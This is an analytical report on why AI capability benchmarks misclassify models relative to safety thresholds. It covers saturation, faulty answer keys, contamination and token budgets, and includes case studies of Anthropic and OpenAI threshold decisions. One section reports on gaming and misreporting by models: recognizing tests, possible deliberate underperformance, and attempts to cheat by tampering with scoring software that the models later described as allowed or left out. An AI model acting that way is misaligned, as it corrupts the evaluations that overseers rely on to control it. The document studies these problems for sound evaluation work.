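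As a score approaches 100%, its sampling error shrinks in percentage points but grows in log-odds. On a 200-question test, the standard error falls from 3.5 points at a score of 50% to 1.5 points at 95%, but on the log-odds scale it more than doubles, from 0.14 to 0.32. On the hypothetical benchmark used earlier to illustrate the Epoch Capabilities Index, a year of frontier progress adds 1.1 to the log-odds. At that rate, the 95% confidence interval covers about six months of progress for a score of 50% and about fourteen months for a score of 95%.

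A saturated test also can't show that a model is below a threshold. Suppose a company promises extra safeguards once a model can carry out hacking tasks that take an expert a week, but the longest tasks in the company's test take an expert 12 hours. A model that fails most of the 12-hour tasks is almost certainly below the threshold, but one that passes them all might be able to do tasks that take an expert 13 hours or three weeks.

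The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has run into this problem with its suite of narrow hacking tests, in which the longest task takes a human 12 hours. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded on nearly all of the longest tasks, so AISI could put a reasonable lower limit on their abilities but only a very uncertain upper one. If a developer assumes that a model can do nothing harder than the hardest tasks in the test, the result is a false negative. Some developers instead apply the safeguards because they can't rule out the ability, which risks a false positive.

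In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined how common saturation is across 60 text benchmarks. For each benchmark, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by its standard error to get R. Their saturation index is exp(−R²), which equals 1 when the top five models tie and falls toward 0 as their scores spread out. They called saturation high when the index was at least 0.7, which means the gap was less than about 0.6 standard errors.

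By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were saturated. Of those less than two years old, 43% were already saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. A regulator therefore can't count on a new benchmark to stay unsaturated for even two years. Keeping the questions private made no visible difference, though only four benchmarks were private. Benchmarks with more questions tended to be less saturated.

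The figure of 29 depends a good deal on how Akhtar and colleagues defined the index. To keep huge benchmarks from dominating, they replaced the number of questions with its square root, so a test of 10,000 questions counts as if it had 100. That enlarges the standard errors and makes more benchmarks look saturated. When they used the full number, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed at the same saturation level out of five, although the ranking barely changed. The index can also be high when the best models all score around 40%. Such a benchmark can still show that a model is below a threshold of 80%.

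### Wrong answer keys

Many benchmarks top out below 100% because some of their answer keys are wrong. If 5% of the keys are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 95%.

*Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) checked part of the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU by hand and found enough errors to justify a corrected version. Corrections can also introduce errors. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) compared its own corrections with that version on 100 shared questions and found one disagreement, where an expert had accidentally replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

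SWE-bench Verified had a much lower ceiling. It scores a model's bug fix by running automatic tests on it, and some of those tests reject fixes that work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model couldn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the audited tasks. One task's tests required a function name that the task description never mentioned.

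That makes about 82 faulty tasks out of 500, or 16%. A model that solved every sound task and no faulty one would score about 84%. The best score was 80.9% when OpenAI published the audit in February 2026, so faults in the test may explain much of the apparent slowdown at around 80%. A model could reach the AI 2025 survey's median forecast of 88% only by passing some of the faulty tasks.

If a rule set its threshold at 85%, a ceiling of 84% would produce false negatives however capable the models became. Repairing a benchmark can change scores a lot. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) gives pass rates before and after the maintainers of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, fixed faulty tasks in version 2.0. The pass rate rose from 5% to 80% on one programming task and from 5% to 69% on another. On a different task it fell from 53% to 37%, because the old version had accepted wrong outputs.

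### Contamination

Benchmark questions often end up on public websites, and developers train models on text from such sites. A model that has seen a question together with its answer may get it right without being able to solve a similar one.

Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, analyzed small models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. To estimate how much this inflated scores, they compared the models' accuracy on the original wording with their accuracy on paraphrases, and subtracted the corresponding gap for a clean model. Standard contamination added 18.7 points on average, and a single pass through the questions added 6.2. Models trained only on the benchmark's official practice questions showed no gain.

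*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) found a smaller effect. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 15,000 clean examples averaged 42.5% on six benchmarks. Replacing about a third of those examples with three copies of the benchmarks raised the average to 53.3%. Training on 1.2 million clean examples produced a higher average, 61.2%, but required far more data.

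Developers rarely publish a model's training data, so outsiders usually have to look for signs of contamination in how the model answers.

One way to detect contamination is to write a new test of the same kind. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) did this for the school mathematics benchmark GSM8k, with a new test called GSM1k. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8k questions word for word tended to drop more, which suggests memorization. The frontier models of the time dropped little or not at all.

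A lower score on new questions doesn't prove contamination, because the new questions may be harder. Xiao and Cheng found that uncontaminated models lost about 21 points on paraphrases of HellaSwag, the common-sense benchmark. Without an uncontaminated model for comparison, a researcher would have concluded that nearly every model was contaminated.

Researchers can check for contamination without rewriting questions by comparing a model's accuracy on questions published before and after its training data ends (*Test of Time*, 2025). A sudden drop at that date suggests the model had seen the older questions. This works only if the developer gives the right date and the newer questions aren't harder.

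The most direct evidence of contamination is verbatim recall. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns about each SWE-bench Verified task. For some tasks, all three models could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the task description. Gemini 3 Flash produced a fix, down to the line numbers, when given only the task's identification number.

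GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. On one of them, its written reasoning included a parameter that the hidden tests required but the description left out, and the software version that had introduced that parameter. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended that other developers do the same. OpenAI didn't estimate how many points contamination had added.

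Claude Mythos later scored 93.9%. If that figure covers all 500 tasks, Mythos failed only about 30, so it must have passed at least 50 of the 82 that OpenAI's engineers had found faulty. A very capable model might infer what a badly written test checks for, but it could also pass by reproducing the original fix from its training data.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gives more recent figures for Chinese models. It tested four base models (models that have only been pretrained) on 20 benchmarks. After a model answered a test question, the researchers let it keep writing and checked whether it produced other questions and answers from the same test that weren't in its input. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash reproduced 96% of the programming benchmark HumanEval this way, including a typo. The researchers then recalculated each score, marking every reproduced question wrong.

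The paper also ran two finished models on 89 programming tasks whose requirements or starting code had been slightly changed.

| Model | Check | Original score | Adjusted score | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hy3-preview-Base (Tencent) | Recalled questions marked wrong | 79.9% | 78.6% | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | Recalled questions marked wrong | 78.0% | 76.5% | 1.5 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base (Xiaomi) | Recalled questions marked wrong | 80.0% | 75.0% | 5.0 |
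| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base (Baidu) | Recalled questions marked wrong | 85.2% | 68.6% | 16.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Modified tasks | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro (Moonshot) | Modified tasks | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 |

The adjusted scores for the base models probably overstate the inflation, because a model might have solved some of the recalled questions anyway. On GSM8k, ERNIE recalled 80% of the questions, and marking them wrong cut its score from 91% to 17%. But those 17 points came from the other 20% of the questions, so it got about 86% of those right. If those questions weren't in its training data, memorization added only about five points. They may well have been in the data even though ERNIE couldn't recite them, in which case this comparison understates the inflation. A fresh test would measure the inflation better than either calculation.

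Contamination mainly causes false positives, and it matters much more for a fixed threshold than for a relative one. Xiao and Cheng ranked 47 public models by their scores on original questions and again by their scores on paraphrases, and the two rankings were almost identical (correlation 0.997). If contamination adds ten points to every model's score, a relative threshold still covers the same models, but a fixed threshold of 60% also covers models that would score 50% without contamination.

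Those 47 models date from the time of Llama 3 or earlier, and the newer evidence is less reassuring. ERNIE fell from first to last among the four base models once the recalled questions were excluded.

### Weak elicitation

Poor elicitation can hide an ability that users would later find. A model working on a long task uses tokens as it reasons, runs commands and checks results, and most evaluations stop it after a fixed number of tokens. If it hasn't finished by then, the evaluator records a failure.

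The best measurement is for hacking, where AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports the 80% time horizon. The horizon at the frontier was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. Under a capability threshold of eight hours, the same model would fall below or above the threshold depending only on the evaluator's token budget.

AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a task takes a person. A token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which matter most for a dangerous-capability threshold. On a simulated company network that takes an expert about 20 hours to break into, no model finished with a budget below 30 million tokens.

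The effect varies widely between benchmarks. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with much more inference compute than published evaluations usually allow.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
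| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two programming benchmarks are small partly because some published evaluations of them already use large token budgets. AISI reports that increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on software tasks by about 25%. The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems and varied a lot between models.

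Letting models submit more than one answer raised scores by another 6 to 17 points, depending on the benchmark. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any submission was right, and in half of the runs they told the model whether each answer was correct. These scores overstate performance in ordinary use, because someone seeking medical advice, for example, has no such help. They are a fairer guide to hacking, because an attacker can usually tell whether a break-in worked.

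A model's score also depends on its tools and computing resources. Pimpale and colleagues' forecasts for SWE-bench Verified put the best agents 33 points ahead of agents with a simple setup. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic reports that one Claude model scored 6 points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with no limits on memory and processing power than with strict limits. Generous limits let the model install large software packages that, under strict limits, used up the memory before it had written any code. On SWE-bench, five times the memory added 1.5 points. Anthropic advises skepticism about differences of less than 3 points unless the setups match. Terminal-Bench has since used Anthropic's method to set resource limits for version 4.0.

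Weak elicitation produces false negatives almost by definition, but it isn't obvious how much elicitation is enough. AISI's answer, like Zvi's, is to keep raising the token budget until the score stops rising. This is expensive, and scores on the hardest hacking tasks were still rising at the largest budgets AISI tried. But tokens keep getting cheaper, so a budget that only a government can afford this year may be ordinary by the time a rule takes effect.

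### Recognizing tests and taking shortcuts

All of this assumes that a model does its best and follows the rules of the test, but it may do neither. A model that can tell a test from ordinary use might behave differently in each.

Models are fairly good at telling tests from real use when asked. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models records of both and asked which were which. Given one record of each kind, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In each of the three closed model families, the newest model did best.

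It is less clear how often models consider unprompted whether they are being tested, because the rate depends on the scenario. Li and colleagues cite earlier findings that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned being tested in up to a third of runs in one kind of safety test. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026), the rate stayed below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models. Models can also suspect a test without writing it down. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, reports signs of such suspicion in the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioral tests.

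A model can recognize a test without underperforming on it. Anthropic found no deliberate underperformance when it monitored its internal use of Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, and reported the same for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September. This is mildly reassuring, but monitoring would probably miss successful underperformance. Nobody has a good estimate of how many points deliberate underperformance lowers a score by on a dangerous-capability test. If it happens, it causes false negatives, and extending the trend from earlier scores wouldn't reveal it if earlier models had also underperformed.

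Shortcuts have the opposite effect, because a model may look up a solution online or interfere with the scoring software and get credit for a task it couldn't do. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that every model it checked sometimes attempted such shortcuts in its hacking tests, though more capable models didn't do so consistently more often. AISI reads the records of its published evaluations to keep these attempts from inflating the results, and it notes that METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol was significantly affected. Asking the model afterward isn't a good way to detect an attempt, because models often described it as allowed or didn't mention it.

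### How distortions bend a trend

A distortion changes the measured growth rate if it grows or shrinks from one generation of models to the next. If it affects every model equally, the growth rate stays the same, as it does with the errors in METR's task times.

Token limits make growth in capability look slower than it is, because newer models make better use of extra tokens and so are held back more than older ones. AISI had estimated from tests with 2.5 million tokens that hacking horizons doubled every 4.7 months. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens. If the same correction applied to the earlier estimate, horizons would double about every 2.9 months and grow 17-fold in a year instead of 6-fold.

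A hidden ceiling bends a trend in the same direction. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI's audit. If the maximum is 100%, that adds 0.35 to the log-odds. If the real maximum was 84%, the models went from solving 90% of the sound tasks to solving 97%, which adds about 1.25. A forecaster who didn't know about the faulty tasks would have underestimated progress by a factor of three and a half. (The true factor is probably smaller, since some models passed faulty tasks.)

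Contamination can make progress look faster than it is if each model generation has seen more of the test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* checked whether two Kimi models mentioned hidden scoring rules that nothing in their instructions or earlier work had revealed. Kimi K3 did so on 1 of 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, and its successor K3.1 Pro did so on 9. Any improvement between the two may therefore be partly recall, in which case extending the trend would overestimate scores on a fresh test.

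Published prediction intervals don't allow for any of this, because every bootstrap sample shares whatever distortion the original scores have.

| Distortion | Typical size | Likely mistake | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling error | 7 points either way on 200 questions at 50% | Either | More questions, repeated runs |
| Saturation | One point at 95% represents five times the ability change of one at 50% | False negative, if the top of the test is taken as the limit of ability | Harder and longer tasks |
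| Wrong answer keys | Ceiling of about 84% on SWE-bench Verified | Mostly false negative | Expert audits, repaired tasks |
| Contamination | 1 to 17 points | False positive | Fresh questions, recall checks |
| Small token budget | 0 to 12 points; sevenfold in hacking horizons | False negative | Raise the budget until scores stop rising |
| Limited computing resources | 1.5 to 6 points | False negative | Calibrated and published limits |
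| Deliberate underperformance | Unknown | False negative | More realistic tests, monitoring |
| Shortcuts | Varies by test | False positive | Review of full transcripts |

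## What have developers decided when the tests were inconclusive?

A developer has to decide whether its model has crossed a capability threshold even when the test results are distorted or conflicting. It usually explains the decision in a system card, the safety report published with a new model. In several of the best-known cases since 2025, the developer could neither show that its model had the dangerous ability nor rule it out, so it applied the stricter safeguards.

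### Claude Opus 4 and the 2.8-fold limit

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties capability thresholds to levels of protection. Until May 2025 the company released all its models under the second level. The third, ASL-3, adds tighter security against model theft and filters that block help with weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) defines the ASL-3 threshold as "the ability to significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

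The phrase "significantly assist" doesn't correspond to a particular test score, so Anthropic set numerical limits for individual tests. Most of these are rule-out tests, in which a low enough score shows that the model is below the capability threshold, but a high score shows only that it might be above it.

The most direct test measured uplift, how much better people do with the model than without it. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and specialists from the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. People with only the internet averaged 25%, and people who also had Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, an uplift of 2.53 times. Anthropic had judged that an uplift of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk.

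| Test | Limit | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon-planning trial | Uplift of 2.8 or less is acceptable | 2.53 | 1.70 |
| Long virology task 1 | Under 50% rules the ability out; over 80% rules it in | 83% | 55% |
| Long virology task 2 | Same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Weapons knowledge | Matches or beats experts on more than 80% of 33 questions | 17 questions | 17 questions |
| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |

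Opus 4's measured uplift of 2.53 was below the limit of 2.8, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule the ability out. The small groups justify that decision. Anthropic reports a spread of 13 points either way around both averages. If that is the standard deviation and each group had nine people, the 95% interval for the uplift runs from about 1.8 to 3.6. If the control group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the uplift would have been above 2.8.

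The other tests gave conflicting results. Opus 4 exceeded the upper limit on one virology task, though only when its best of five attempts was counted, and scored between the limits on the other. It did slightly worse than its predecessor on weapons knowledge. The virology questions with images were no longer informative, because the predecessor had already outscored the experts on them.

Anthropic's policy requires the higher level of protection both when a model reaches the threshold and when the company has not yet determined that the model is "sufficiently far below" it, as Anthropic explained in its announcement. The company applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 for the second reason. It continued to study whether the model needed the protections and said it might later remove them.

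Claude Sonnet 4, released at the same time, also scored between the limits on both virology tasks. Anthropic's own scheme calls for more evaluation in that case, but the company used its judgment and kept the model at the second level. It based the decision on the model's lower uplift and on the views of Deloitte's specialists, who found it about as helpful as its predecessor. The uplift figure came from an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the released one. Anthropic planned more tests but didn't expect them to change the decision.

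A forecast also influenced the outcome for Opus 4. After releasing Claude Sonnet 3.7 in early 2025, Anthropic expected that future models would soon approach or cross the threshold, and decided to give its next top model the stronger protections whatever the tests showed. An imprecise forecast was sufficient as long as it gave Anthropic time to get the filters ready.

### OpenAI's "High" ratings

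OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main thresholds for each kind of danger. OpenAI doesn't release a model rated "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For a model rated "Critical", it also requires safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

OpenAI gave its first "High" rating in biology to ChatGPT agent in July 2025, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm", which is the threshold for that rating. ChatGPT agent beat the average human on virology troubleshooting, but so did the much older GPT-4o. On questions about laboratory protocols, it did better than OpenAI's other models but worse than the median expert. Seven outside specialists who tried the model rated its success at about 7.7 out of 10, but noted that some of its mistakes could set a semi-experienced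 person back by months.

OpenAI's reason was that earlier models had already been on the verge of crossing the threshold. The improvements since then each looked minor, but together they could take a model across it. A developer that compares each model only with the last one can miss a threshold that its models cross in small steps, and OpenAI's approach guards against this. OpenAI gave GPT-5's reasoning model the same rating for the same reason.

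Participants in the AI 2025 survey had given this change of rating a 30% chance. OpenAI made the change out of caution, whether or not the model could help a novice. Forecasting an official classification therefore partly means forecasting what a company will do when it is unsure what its model can do.

OpenAI rates a model "High" in cybersecurity if it removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", either by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets or by automating the search for useful vulnerabilities and ways to exploit them. In November 2025, OpenAI rated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below this threshold but expected capabilities to keep rising rapidly. Three months later, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model it rated "High" in cybersecurity.

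OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says that severe attacks in the past required three skills, and OpenAI has a benchmark for each. It calls good results on all three benchmarks "necessary but not sufficient" for a "High" rating. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass them all, so OpenAI treated it as "High" without being certain that it had the abilities the rating requires.

| Skill | Benchmark | GPT-5.2-Codex (below "High") | GPT-5.3-Codex ("High") |
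|---|---|---|---|
| Finding advanced exploits | Professional hacking puzzles | About the same | About the same |
| Consistency | CVE-Bench (flaws in web applications) | 87% | 90% |
| Attacks from start to finish | Simulated networks | 8 of 15 | 12 of 15 |

The two models differ only slightly on some tests. OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below the threshold because it wasn't consistent enough, but the two models scored three points apart on the consistency benchmark. OpenAI ran 34 problems three times each, so three points is about three attempts out of 102. The improvement is clearer on the simulated networks, though a model passes a scenario there if just one of 16 attempts succeeds. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had passed nine of the same scenarios, one more than the newer GPT-5.2-Codex.

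There was also evidence that the rating was premature. The security company Irregular tested GPT-5.3-Codex on CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks, and the model solved none of them. But Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports average success rates on that benchmark of 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that September. Even if the "High" rating was a false positive in February, the same rating would probably have been correct for a newer model within months.

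### From "cannot rule out" to "Critical"

GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case in which a developer started with a precautionary rating and then confirmed it. A model is "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them, all without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies from start to finish against well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

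OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7, 2026, that the company couldn't rule out that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI had reached that view the night before, after a few days of tests. It immediately paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring the model wherever it acted as an agent. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model did meet the threshold. The company released Astra two days later, with tighter limits on its most advanced hacking abilities.

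Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks. Because OpenAI worried about contamination, it built a new version from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on these too, and used two unreported flaws in its attempts. In expert-led tests, it also found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system and combined them into working attacks. Contamination can't easily explain these discoveries, since a model can't have memorized a flaw that nobody had published.

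A browser and an operating system may not count as "many" critical systems. Irregular's tests on real software and hardware leave the same doubt. Astra's success rate on the "Hard" challenges was 39%, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any "Elite" ones.

### The hardest simulated network

The UK's AI Security Institute supplied outside evidence three months later. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network that security specialists had reviewed. The network had stronger controls than the institute's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in, so a model had to find its own route to succeed.

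| Date | Network | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones: small, weakly defended | Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 of 32 steps on average |
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | Solved in 3 of 10 attempts; 22 of 32 steps on average |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy: larger controls, no planted route | GPT-5.6 Sol | Never solved |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | Solved in all 11 completed runs |
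| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved in all 12 runs |

The April figures come from AISI, and Mythos Preview was the first model to solve that easier network. A fault in the test equipment stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run on Zero Energy (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of compute (Thesis9, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026). The institute hadn't expected such fast progress (Geo News, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026).

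The test conditions favored the models. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. This makes sense for measuring ability, but it makes the results weak evidence of what a member of the public could do with the released product. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error initially gave the models more access than the institute had intended.

The institute thinks the result supports OpenAI's "Critical" rating of both models. The result fits the second condition, about new attack strategies, especially well because nobody had planted a route. Whether Zero Energy counts as a well-protected target is less clear. In February, OpenAI wrote that its own simulated networks did not represent hardened targets because they lacked defenses and monitoring that could interrupt an attack. Zero Energy had stronger controls, but it also had no active defenders. A fast run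 costs $50, so an attacker could afford many failures, though on a real network each failure might alert someone.

Zero Energy was the institute's hardest network, but it is already saturated, because the first two models to solve it did so in every run they finished.

### Could a test miss a sudden jump?

In biology, Anthropic now judges its models against the higher of two thresholds. Its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 treats that model as having reached the lower one, which concerns known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The higher one concerns novel weapons, and in November Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in a post on the release, but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance.

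Anthropic's earlier experience supports the doubt. When it tested Claude Opus 4 for help with novel weapons, one set of questions about unusual biology had no clear passing score. Its designers expected human experts to get about 10%, while Opus 4 averaged 45% and its predecessor 41%. Anthropic took the similar scores as only weak evidence that the model was safe, because gradual gains can make it hard to tell when a model crosses a threshold. In a separate set of computational tasks, models could get some high scores by looking up published answers. Anthropic may have better tests by now, but help with novel weapons is hard to test, since a question with a known answer isn't a good measure of help with something new.

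In cybersecurity, performance on Zero Energy jumped from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. Testing Astra before release would reveal the jump, but a developer that had tested only Sol would have learned little about how soon it was coming. That matters if safeguards take longer to build than the next model takes to arrive. The "cannot rule out" practice helps only if the developer also applies it to the next model, as Anthropic did before Opus 4.

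### Does a high score mean a real danger?

All of these decisions assume that test scores are related to harm. For biology, the best evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks in a real laboratory to complete harmless tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the safety filters off.

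The main measure was how many people finished the three core tasks. Four of 77 people in the AI group did (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. On growing cells, the task where AI seemed to help most, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference just short of statistical significance.

Benchmarks from the same period suggested much more risk than the trial did. Claude Opus 4, one of the models in the trial, had beaten expert virologists on troubleshooting questions. Epoch AI found that models were clearly outscoring human experts and approaching perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests of biological risk. A rule that treated outscoring expert virologists as proof that a model makes novices dangerous would probably have produced a false positive.

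Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical terms, but a novice may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong. On one task the models often suggested incorrect materials, and the AI group did no better than the internet group at requesting the right ones. Hands-on skills may also be hard to learn from text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

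Forecasters usually underestimate benchmark scores, but in this trial they overestimated both how well the novices would do and how much AI would help them. Before the results were known, biology experts and superforecasters expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. One trial can't establish a pattern, but it is a reason not to assume that danger rises as fast as benchmark scores.

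But the trial doesn't show that AI was useless. So few people finished that the researchers had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Combining the evidence from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval is compatible with anything from a slight hindrance to a substantial benefit. The AI group also got further through the tasks. Of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, 21 were reached by a higher share of the AI group than of the group without AI.

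We therefore can't tell from the trial whether Anthropic's decision on Opus 4 was a false positive. The trial's estimate of 1.4 is lower than the 2.53 from Anthropic's planning trial, which fits Anthropic's warning that written plans are a much weaker guide to real attacks. But the two numbers measure different things, and an average novice isn't the most worrying user. Several of OpenAI's specialists had said the real threat was a resourceful novice willing to persist.

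The most important objection is that the trial tested old models. Hong and colleagues advise against using it to estimate the worst-case risk from frontier models, because newer models make fewer errors and people are getting better at using them. A regulator can learn a good deal from the trial about the value of mid-2025 benchmarks, but much less about Claude Mythos 5.2.

The gap between tests and reality is probably smaller in hacking than in biology, because both the tests and real attacks happen on computers and need no laboratory skills. Astra found flaws in real software, and the models in the Hugging Face incident broke into a real company's systems. Simulated networks still lack the active defenders of a well-run real network, but that is a smaller obstacle than teaching a novice to keep cells alive.

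Trials like this one are also slow. OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 while the participants were still in the laboratory. By the time Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, OpenAI had been treating its models as "High" in biology for seven months.

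## How often would these errors misclassify a model?

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how often an AI threshold misclassifies models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes outside audits of leading AI companies, discusses the trade-off between false positives and false negatives but gives no rates for either. The misclassification rate therefore has to be calculated from the size of the errors, with assumptions where measurements are missing.

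*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) contains the closest published work, a theoretical model in which evaluators test for different levels of danger and take the highest level detected as their estimate. The chance of missing a threshold crossing altogether is e^(−k × L), where k is the detection rate per unit of danger and L is how far the tests reach beyond the threshold. With a threshold at 5, tests that reach 10 and a rate of 0.5, the chance is e^(−2.5), or 8%. If the rate drops to 0.1 for danger levels above 6, because nobody has had time to build tests for those levels, the chance rises to 41%.

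Bova and colleagues chose their numbers for illustration and assumed that tests never raise a false alarm, so their model can't produce a false positive. It does show that tests just above a threshold matter a lot. When they moved the threshold up to where tests were scarce, the chance of a miss exceeded 80%.

### One model

Suppose a forecast puts a model at a distance d from the threshold. If forecast errors follow a bell curve centered on zero, with standard deviation σ, then:

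chance of being on the wrong side = Φ(−d/σ)

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. For example, Φ(−1) is 16% and Φ(−2) is 2.3%.

Suppose the threshold on some benchmark is 60%, the forecast is 50%, and σ is 8.2 points. The forecast is then 10 points, or 1.22 standard deviations, below the threshold. The probability that the model will turn out to be above the threshold, and so be a false negative, is Φ(−1.22), or 11%.

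| Forecast score | Chance of a true score above 60%, σ = 8.2 points | The same, σ = 16.4 points |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.7% | 11% |
| 50% | 11% | 27% |
| 55% | 27% | 38% |
| 59% | 45% | 48% |

Doubling σ increases the risk of misclassification most, in relative terms, for the model that seemed safest. The risk grows about fifteenfold at a forecast of 40% but hardly changes at 59%, because the risk there was already close to 50%.

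The 8.2 points, used here only as an example, is the backtest error of the best method that Pimpale and colleagues tried. When they predicted a model's score on a benchmark from its performance on other benchmarks, the error was still 6.8 points. That figure covers all their models, not only frontier ones. If it applied here, an evaluator who already had the model's other scores would cut the 11% risk only to 7%.

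Engineers face the same problem in factories, where an inspector approves a production process if its measured consistency exceeds a fixed value. *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) points out that a process exactly at the limit passes about half the time. *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval* (2026) adds that the rates of wrongful approval and wrongful rejection both depend on the process's true consistency and on the sample size. Lawmakers can therefore guarantee a given error rate, such as 5%, only for models at a stated distance from the threshold.

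The formula does reasonably well on the one small set of real cases available. In Epoch AI's test of its compute estimates, two of the seven listed estimates fell on the wrong side of 10^25 FLOP. The average error was a factor of 2.2, which corresponds to a σ of about 0.43 in log10 units. With this σ, the formula gives an expected 1.0 misclassifications among the seven models and a 27% chance of two or more. The two misclassified models were the two closest to the threshold.

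### Many models

A regulator who wants to know how many models the rule will misclassify has to add up these chances. If there are f models per unit of distance, spread evenly around the threshold, and the errors are unbiased, the sum comes to:

expected false negatives = expected false positives = fσ/√(2π) ≈ 0.4fσ

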